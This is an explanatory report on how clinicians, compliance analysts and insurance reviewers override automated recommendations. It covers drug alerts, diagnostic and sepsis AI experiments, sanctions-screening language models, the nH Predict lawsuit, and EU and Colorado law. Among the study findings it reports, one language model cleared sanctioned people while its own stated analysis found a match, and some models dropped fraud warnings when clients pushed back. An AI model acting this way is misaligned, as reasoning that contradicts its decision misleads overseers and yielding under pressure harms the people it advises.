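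The share of valid alerts that doctors accept is a better measure than the share of overrides that are appropriate for judging whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones. If 90 of every 100 alerts are needless, a doctor who overrides them all without reading will be right 90% of the time. In the Boston intensive care units, prescribers accepted 107 high-dose alerts and wrongly overrode 159. If all 107 were valid, prescribers accepted 40% of the 266 valid alerts. The true share could be much lower, because the reviewers judged only the overrides and didn't check whether the accepted alerts were valid.

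### What happened to the patients

Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides in intensive care led to the patient receiving the drug, compared with 791 of the 1,259 appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers later caught many of the errors. The same mistakes might cause more harm in a hospital with fewer checks after an override.

Wong and colleagues report 5.0 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 inappropriate overrides that reached a patient, and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Those rates come from one injury among 20 cases and ten among 791. They describe the difference as highly significant, but one injury is too few to support that. If the 11 injuries had fallen at random among the 811 cases, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of at least one in the group of 20.

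The evidence is stronger for other alerts. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which harm was up to six times as common after inappropriate overrides of allergy, interaction, age and kidney alerts as after appropriate ones (16.5 versus 2.7 injuries per 100 overrides that reached a patient). Nearly all of these injuries had other possible causes, since patients in intensive care may become confused or develop heart problems for many reasons.

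Ten of the 11 injuries after high-dose alerts followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate. Five of those ten came from drugs that patients had already been taking at home. These studies can't show what would have happened if the prescriber had obeyed the alert. Withholding a sedative or an antibiotic can also hurt a patient, and none of the harm figures include injuries caused by cancelling treatment in response to an alert.

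### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after receiving too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes it as a shift from careful thought to quick, habitual responses. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that once overriding becomes a habit, clinicians also dismiss the few alerts that could prevent harm.

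Clinicians who get more alerts tend to override more of them. In the Boston outpatient study, the 40 prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing cites research in UK hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than ten. Neither comparison proves that the number of alerts caused the overrides. A kidney specialist, for example, may get many alerts and have good reasons to override them.

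Doctors can also dismiss one type of alert while obeying another. In the same Boston intensive care units, prescribers overrode more than 90% of dose alerts but only about 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. This suggests they were still reading the alerts, or at least had learned which types to take seriously. Researchers could test alert fatigue directly by switching off needless alerts for a random half of doctors and checking whether they accepted more of the valid alerts than the other doctors did.

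### Using machine learning to filter alerts

Several groups are trying to reduce needless alerts with machine learning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes results from MedAware, a commercial system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, but its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions.

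It is unclear whether the last figure is per alert or in total. Suppose the old system produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed the prescription after 1% of them, or 100. If the new system produced 100 alerts and doctors changed the prescription after 8%, that would be eight changes. Doctors would have far fewer interruptions, but they would also make 92 fewer changes. Whether patients were safer would depend on how many of those 92 had been worth making.

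MedAware also found problems that existing rules missed. At two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers checked a random sample of the alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% of them clinically valid. If doctors overrode 90% of alerts this good, at least three-quarters of their overrides would be mistakes. A hospital that installs a better system therefore needs its doctors to stop overriding most alerts, even if doing so worked reasonably well with the old system.

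Evidence for filtering is still limited. The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing reports that single-site studies have shown that systems can feasibly learn from prescribers' responses which alerts to suppress. The prototype in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), which uses free-text notes on past reactions, outperformed conventional allergy alerts, but only on synthetic patients. Filtering also makes some errors harder to find, because a valid alert that is wrongly removed leaves no override record, whereas a needless alert does when a doctor overrides it.

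### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A drug alert comes after the doctor has made a decision, but diagnostic AI often gives its answer while the doctor is still deciding, so a wrong answer can influence the doctor's judgment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when such a system starts to fail.

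In their experiment, 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although the researchers call them all physicians. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had scripted its answers to get worse, from 90% correct in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In those last ten cases, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

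Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI was good, they did worse than the AI, so their overrides introduced more errors than they removed. In the other three blocks, when the AI was bad, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done without seeing its answer, so their overrides corrected only some of the errors it caused.

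In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by overriding the AI. They did so in 58% of cases and accepted the wrong answer in the other 42%. After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

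### Why deciding first did not help

One proposed remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they examine the evidence for themselves. Half the participants did this and could then revise their answer, while the other half saw the AI's answer before the recording. In the last block, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. Each group had 24 people and the block had only ten cases, so this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

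Participants who decided first often had the right answer and then gave it up. The accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

Such doubt could be quite reasonable in a single case. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then

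chance that the AI is right when they disagree = (0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%.

A doctor who believes the AI's advertised accuracy should defer to it in nearly every disagreement, however carefully she listened first. Deciding before she sees the AI's answer makes her opinion independent, but doesn't give her a reason to trust it over the AI's. She would need evidence that the AI had become less accurate, and participants apparently got no feedback on their answers.

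The experiment has other limits. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order and collapsed within 40 cases, but a real fault might be subtler or intermittent. The mismatched pictures make it hard to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong answers alone. Participants also had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, such as age group and sex. A doctor at the bedside could take a history, check vital signs or order a scan.

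*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a more realistic test, a randomised simulation in which physicians got AI diagnostic suggestions during a consultation. The AI seemed to improve their diagnoses overall. Physicians may have relied on it too much when its suggestion was wrong, but the comparison was inconclusive.

### Advice on treating sepsis

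Doctors handled poor advice much better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines choices about intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI, a deep learning model, finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

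The researchers first compared the AI's recommendations with the treatments that doctors had given 6,928 patients. Overall, following the AI was associated with better outcomes, but the advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Doctors are most likely to want help with complex cases, so the researchers built their experiment around six of them.

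They recruited 228 US critical care physicians, who each chose treatments for four to six written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the panel's top rating. The physicians were randomly assigned to one of three types of advice, and each also decided one case with no advice. The last column shows how often physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice:

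| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw a list of options to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them only 4% of the time, compared with 16% without advice. The researchers had expected the less direct advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes by leaving them more room to think.

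Departing from the single recommendation clearly helped physicians, who would have made far fewer optimal choices by always following it. It is less certain that seeing the recommendation helped, because the difference between the 56.3% for physicians who saw it and the 47.1% for unaided physicians was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). The experiment supports letting physicians override the AI in complex cases, but it does not show that a hospital should buy the AI.

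### Changing part of a recommendation

The physicians often modified the recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid by amount of fluid and use of vasopressors. If the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, a neighbouring treatment might include the same amount of fluid but no vasopressor.

Physicians chose the exact plan the AI recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they had no advice. This effect was not clearly weaker when the advice was poor, which suggests some over-reliance. But given poor advice, they also chose a plan neighbouring the recommended one 39% of the time, compared with 26% without advice (*p* = 0.09). These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than they did without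 advice.

The researchers think a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and move partway towards the AI's advice. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look at the patient again, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. The explanation is plausible, but the results come from only six cases. If the best treatment happened to be close to a poor recommendation in two or three of them, moving partway would appear to improve decisions, but in other cases it could lead physicians away from the right treatment.

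The expert ratings may also favour the physicians. A panel of doctors will tend to approve of what good doctors normally do, so if the AI recommended an unconventional but better treatment, the panel would count it as a mistake. Patient survival would be a fairer test, but researchers can't observe how a patient in a written case would have responded to treatment.

### When clinicians can tell that the machine is wrong

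Clinicians seem to catch errors best when they can check the recommendation against other information. A prescriber who sees a high-dose alert for insulin can compare the dose with the hospital's guidelines, and the sepsis physicians had a detailed description of the patient. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could open the family's files when the score was wrong. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little besides their own hearing to check a system they believed was 96% accurate. They also had to choose between two answers, so they couldn't move partway towards the AI's recommendation as the sepsis physicians did.

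A doctor who can spot a wrong recommendation may still not notice that the system has begun to fail. Suppose again that the doctor is right 75% of the time alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about three cases out of ten. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree in four or five. One doctor could easily attribute the extra disagreements to chance or a run of hard cases. A hospital that pooled 500 cases would expect disagreements to rise from about 150 to 225, an increase far too large to be explained by chance.

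Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures. Having doctors decide first did not improve their decisions in the experiment, but it could help hospitals detect failures because it records an opinion that the AI has not influenced. If doctors see the AI's answer first and mostly go along with it, the override rate may barely change while the system gets worse. Asking for a first opinion in every case would take time, but a hospital could do it in a random sample. A rise in disagreements would be a reason to check the AI, although the cause might instead be a change in the mix of patients or the arrival of new doctors.

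## Reviewers of financial-crime alerts and insurance claims

Compliance analysts and insurance reviewers mostly work through queues of cases about people they will never meet. At a bank, software compares customers' names with sanctions lists and flags unusual payments. An analyst closes or escalates each alert, and the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities if the suspicion is serious. At a health insurer, a system checks claims against the plan's rules and recommends paying or denying them. US health insurers process more than five billion claims a year, and a large plan's system may produce thousands of recommendations a day, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare.

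A basic alert only flags a case for review, so closing it isn't quite an override. Analysts close most alerts because as many as 95–98% of flagged transactions are false alarms, according to a 2021 estimate by Lannoo and Parlour. Overrides become possible once a model also recommends what to do with the alert. There is little direct evidence on whether those overrides help. Most of the relevant studies survey analysts' opinions, test models without reviewers, or use members of the public instead of professionals.

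### Minutes per case

Suppose an insurer's system produces 4,000 recommendations a day, and 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day on them. Then

time per case = (20 × 360 minutes) ÷ 4,000 = 1.8 minutes.

Reading a medical record and comparing it with the policy might take 12 minutes. The insurer would need 133 reviewers to do that for every case. Knight describes the usual compromise, in which reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch. If the 20 reviewers spend 12 minutes on each of the 400 most complex cases, they have 40 seconds for each of the other 3,600, which is long enough to spot a missing form but not to phone the patient's doctor.

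Limited review time also restricts how often people can override. Accepting a recommendation takes a click, while overriding it usually means finding evidence and writing down a reason. If accepting takes one minute and overriding takes ten, a reviewer with 200 cases and six hours can override at most 17 of them. If 30 recommendations are wrong, she would have to let 13 errors through even if she recognised all 30 immediately. Her override rate of 8.5% would reflect the insurer's staffing more than the quality of its system.

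Firms have a strong financial reason to keep reviews short. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology vendor's executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The share would differ for alerts or claims, but adding reviewers can easily use up much of what a firm saved by automating.

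### Why mistakes stay hidden

Banks rarely look again at an alert once an analyst has closed it. If the customer was laundering money, the bank may find out years later from a prosecution, or never. It also seldom learns whether a suspicious activity report was right. When the police don't respond, the customer may be innocent, or the police may be too busy or investigating in secret. A lender at least sees whether the people it approved repay, but a compliance department may not learn whether it was right to close an alert or to report a customer.

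As with drug alerts, the overall share of correct decisions is a poor measure, because most alerts are needless. Suppose 300 of 10,000 alerts are genuine, and staff escalate 500 alerts, including 250 of the genuine ones. They have missed 50 genuine alerts, a sixth of the total, among the 9,500 they closed. A supervisor who rechecks 200 closed alerts at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the misses.

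A bank could recheck many more alerts, ideally through blind re-review, but that takes up analysts' time. It could also add invented customers, for whom it knows the right answer, to the queue. If analysts couldn't tell these customers from real ones, the bank could measure how many genuine cases its staff catch without waiting for a prosecution.

### What compliance staff say about their own judgment

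In a survey of 1,497 anti-money-laundering specialists from 109 countries, many said they relied heavily on their firm's procedures. The survey consisted of five one-question polls in LinkedIn groups, with 250 to 576 respondents each. In one poll, 54% said their organisation's policy most influences the quality of a risk decision.

The evidence that staff fear repercussions comes from follow-up interviews with only nine specialists. All of them favoured reporting any transaction they didn't fully understand. Some reported unusual transactions even after the customer had given satisfactory evidence, and one wanted to "be on the safer side with the regulators". Another said they always filed a document to justify a decision not to report.

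If these attitudes are common, analysts will be more willing to override a recommendation to close an alert than a recommendation to report it. An unnecessary report has little consequence for the analyst, whereas missing a launderer could lead to a fine for the bank and trouble for whoever closed the alert. In Kentucky, a recommendation may have protected judges from blame for being lenient, but analysts seem to need more protection than that. Too much caution also leaves investigators with extra reports to sort through.

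Caution can affect some customers more than others. Even after a thorough review, one interviewee lacked confidence in documents from people in high-risk countries. An analyst who overrode a recommendation on that basis would be acting on a general suspicion of where the customer lives, not on private information about the customer. The survey can't show how often this happens, because it collected opinions from self-selected respondents and didn't examine their decisions.

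### Language models that clear sanctions alerts

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether three language models that a bank can run on its own computers could do an analyst's first check. The test used 12,200 invented customers based on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Some were listed people with respelled names or small errors in their dates of birth, and others were innocent people, many with similar names.

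The models followed a written policy that allowed them to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. The date of birth had to conflict with every date on the list entry, or the name had to be truly different. A small slip, such as swapping the day and month, didn't count as a conflict. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared customers only when their dates conflicted:

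| Who decides | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 | Listed people cleared, of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 86 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 17 |

The models saved work mainly by clearing innocent customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname. The rule couldn't evaluate names, so it escalated all of these customers. But the models also cleared about 2% of the listed people, which would put a bank in breach of sanctions.

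The models at first appeared to pass Huyut's preregistered safety test, which allowed them to miss up to two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. Huyut then found a mistake in the program that generated the customers. It had given 21 listed people dates that really did conflict under the policy, so the rule correctly cleared most of them, but the analysis counted these as misses. With those 21 people excluded, as in the table's last column, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed.

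The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek's model mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, while Gemma often treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen's model found the name and date compatible but cleared the customer anyway. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have seen a correct analysis and might have approved the wrong decision. Software could easily catch such contradictions by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision.

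Huyut concludes that people should review the alerts a model clears, rather than the ones it escalates. A reviewer who saw only Gemma's escalations could have corrected at most seven mistakes, all harmless to the bank, and would never have seen the 17 listed people it cleared. Those 17 made up only about 1% of the customers Gemma cleared, so finding them would still have taken work. At a real bank the share would be far lower, because listed people are much rarer among its customers. Huyut therefore also recommends leaving dates to the rule and escalating every doubt about a name, though the study didn't test this combination.

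More listed people escaped before review because the name search produced no alerts for them, which left reviewers with nothing to override. The search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, including 62 of the 200 whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings.

The study had no human analysts, so it can't show whether analysts would have cleared fewer listed people than the models did. The models were moderately sized and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better. Huyut works for a bank but used no bank data.

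### Fraud warnings that clients don't want to hear

Reviewers who deal directly with customers may also face pressure to drop a correct warning. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 members of the public playing financial advisers. Each adviser assessed a legitimate, risky or fraudulent investment, and some then heard from a client who was eager to invest.

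People endorsed the fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time before the client pushed back, while the models never did. Once the client pressed them, 16–26% of people said they had dropped their warning, depending on the kind of fraud and how the client had first asked. The models dropped theirs in 0–8% of cases. The figures for people are self-reported. The rates were lower when a language model rated people's written replies, but more than a quarter of those replies were too short or off-topic to rate.

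The models' perfect record on fraud partly reflects their general caution. They endorsed only 44% of the legitimate investments, such as an index fund, while people endorsed 78%. If people like these participants could override the models, they might remove some correct warnings about fraud but also some needless doubts about sound investments. The experiment didn't test this, because the participants never saw the models' advice. The participants also weren't professionals, and an analyst with training and access to a client's payment history might resist pressure much better.

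GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, began with strong warnings but weakened them sharply under pressure, while Claude and Gemini slightly strengthened theirs. Because models differ in this way, a bank would need to test the one it uses.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Insurance reviewers can face pressure from their employer to agree with the system. Families of Medicare Advantage patients make this a central allegation in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action they filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to Americans aged 65 and over.

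The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It uses data on earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need care, such as in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs call it an AI model and say the company used it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's estimate and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't.

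If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room to override the tool, since 1% of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could have extended one stay only by shortening others. Either way, a low override rate would be very weak evidence about the tool's accuracy.

The length of the stays wouldn't show whether the tool was accurate either. If an insurer stops paying on the day the tool predicts, many patients will leave around then because they can't afford to stay. Their stays will then match the prediction, even if they needed another two weeks.

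UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, but doesn't make coverage decisions. Those, it says, are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, since a tool with no formal role in a decision can still influence it if managers measure staff against its estimates.

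In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish how UnitedHealth used the tool or what it told its staff.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

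The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients or their families win more than 90% of appeals against its denials. They add that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. These figures can't establish an error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, 0.2% would be 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Even if every successful appeal meant that the denial was wrong, we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

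People who appeal probably differ from those who don't. They may have stronger cases, better records or a relative with time to pursue the insurer, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, so some of the worst mistakes may never be discovered.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The patient's doctor may have sent new records, or the insurer may have decided that paying was cheaper than contesting the appeal. When the first decision was wrong, the reversal doesn't show whether the mistake came from the recommendation or the reviewer. A patient might win an appeal because the reviewer accepted a bad recommendation to deny care or overrode a good recommendation to pay for it.

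An insurer could estimate the error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. If it also sampled approvals and recorded the original recommendations, it could find out whether overrides removed more errors than they added. Even a sample of 500 denials would be far more useful than the 20 appeals in this example.

### Arizona's medical director rule

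Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, tries to prevent insurers from denying care on a system's recommendation alone. According to Knight, before a health plan denies a claim or prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) because care isn't medically necessary, a medical director must review that denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

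Insurers can still use software to gather records, apply rules and make recommendations. The director can accept a recommendation as long as she has assessed the case herself. Approving a list of denials with a single click would not meet the requirement to review each one.

Like Allegheny County's default for high-risk families, the rule makes it harder to commit the more harmful mistake, which here is denying necessary care. But it doesn't help a patient whose insurer refuses payment for another reason, such as an error in the eligibility records.

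The time directors can spend reviewing each proposed denial depends on how many directors the insurer employs. If an insurer proposes 300 medical-necessity denials a day and has two directors who each spend six hours reviewing them, they have 2.4 minutes per denial. The insurer would need ten directors to spend 12 minutes on each. It could also reduce the workload by proposing fewer denials, which might protect more patients than the reviews do.

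It is hard to tell from outside whether a director has exercised independent judgment. Knight says that most plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that existed at the time. Knight proposes that insurers preserve all of these to help a patient or auditor reconstruct the case. CureIS has a commercial interest in this argument. A complete file also wouldn't prove that the director had read it.

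### Financial regulators' doubts

In 2026 financial regulators began to question publicly whether having a person check each output is a workable control. Participants from banks and insurers had already told the Bank of England in late 2025 that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

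*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported similar views from officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. The officials thought that overseeing individual outputs was not an adequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that it was more important for someone to be responsible for the whole process.

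The Bank's deputy governor went further in June, saying in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person to check every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic" and that firms might need more sophisticated governance (Breeden, 2026). Reuters described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had said existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026). Breeden was talking about agents that trade or make payments, where people may have only moments to intervene. Analysts usually have longer to decide on an alert, so the argument applies less directly to compliance work, though the large number of cases creates a similar problem.

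The Financial Stability Board took a more moderate position in its June consultation on good practice, which lists several forms of oversight. One is to have a human approve every decision, which may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Others include having a human step in only when the system is uncertain, keeping a switch to stop the system, and letting customers appeal. The consultation had closed by the time Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) appeared in August.

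Under the proposals, reviewers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer with 40 seconds per claim has little ability to intervene, even if she has the authority. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth would have given staff a strong incentive not to intervene. The Financial Stability Board suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their review decisions, which would mean dropping such targets.

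It also suggests that firms track overrides and look for patterns. A reviewer who always approves an AI agent's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, while frequent overrides may mean that the agent is performing badly. These are sensible warning signs, but a reviewer who approves everything may just have received good recommendations. A firm could tell which is happening by occasionally giving reviewers a recommendation it knows to be wrong, and stopping the case before it affects a customer.

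Letting customers appeal is a useful safeguard for those who do. But if the plaintiffs' figure is right, only 0.2% of the patients whom the insurer turned down appealed, and the rest never had a second person look at their case.

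## What the law expects of a reviewer, and a test of that expectation

Arizona's rule for medical directors covers one kind of insurance decision, but three broader laws set expectations for reviewers in hiring, lending and several other fields. The EU's AI Act requires companies to put a capable reviewer in charge of certain systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 regulates tools that materially influence a decision, and the state's new rules presume that a recommendation did so whenever the decision-maker saw it.

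### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, which include tools that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or help price health insurance. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as an employer or a bank, which uses it. Some of the older tools in the studies of courts and lenders may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

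Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. Providers must design a high-risk system so that a reviewer can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. The reviewer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The system must also have a stop button or something similar.

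Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty falls too heavily on providers, since the bias also depends on conditions that providers don't control. For example, a provider can display a warning but can't stop an employer from giving a recruiter 200 applications to review in a morning. Awareness is also hard to enforce. A recruiter may know about automation bias and still accept a bad ranking, so they question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

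Article 26 covers some of those working conditions by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch.

The Act's rules on logs also leave out much of what an analyst of overrides would want. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace problems later. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd, and that list includes the identity of the people who checked the result. The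 Act doesn't explicitly require a hiring tool's log to show whether the recruiter overrode a ranking or why.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

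### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers simple scores as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to state more plainly when automated decisions are allowed.

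Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company can escape it by having a person take part. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, where they wrote that oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies an automatic score without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

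The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

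This in effect makes the override rate relevant to a legal question. If a bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, its 1% override rate suggests that the score determines the decision. The bank may override so rarely because the score is right 99% of the time, but Article 22 concerns whether a person makes the decision, however accurate the score is.

Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process at Uber. Several drivers had lost access to the Uber app after the company's software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its risk team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't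 explained its employees' qualifications or knowledge, and they hadn't spoken to the drivers before deciding.

Requiring two people to agree may be a weak safeguard, because both may look at the same fraud signal and have no information that the software lacks. A conversation with the driver could have provided information that only the driver had, such as an innocent reason for an odd series of trips. Following the appeal court's reasoning could therefore improve decisions as well as satisfy a formality that Uber had missed.

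### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) bases its coverage on the recommendation's influence rather than the person's involvement. It regulates a tool that "materially influences" a decision, which means that the tool's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, lending, housing and public benefits. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, so it can include an old statistical score.

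Several of the settings where researchers have studied overrides are mostly exempt from the act. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes checks for money laundering, sanctions and fraud. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms count as compliant. Most of the act doesn't apply to hospitals and other organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The list of covered fields doesn't mention bail or sentencing.

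Colorado's law also has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. Under the GDPR, a recruiter who seriously reviews a recommendation can take the decision outside Article 22, but in Colorado the recruiter may still have relied on the tool enough for the law to apply.

The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, adopted rules in November 2026 that make this harder for employers to dispute. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding

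- independently analysed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and
- had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer couldn't rebut it if she had just hired the first name on the list.

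The rules also count a company's decision as evidence if it was inconsistent with the output. An override shows that the manager was able to disagree, but not that she was right, and counting overrides as evidence could encourage managers to disagree for the sake of it.

An earlier draft would have created a stronger incentive to override. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the presumption in the October version applied only when the decision matched the output, so any override would have avoided it. Under the adopted rules, an override is just one piece of evidence, and an employer can rebut the presumption without one by showing that a careful review ended in agreement with the output.

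### A second look for people who are turned down

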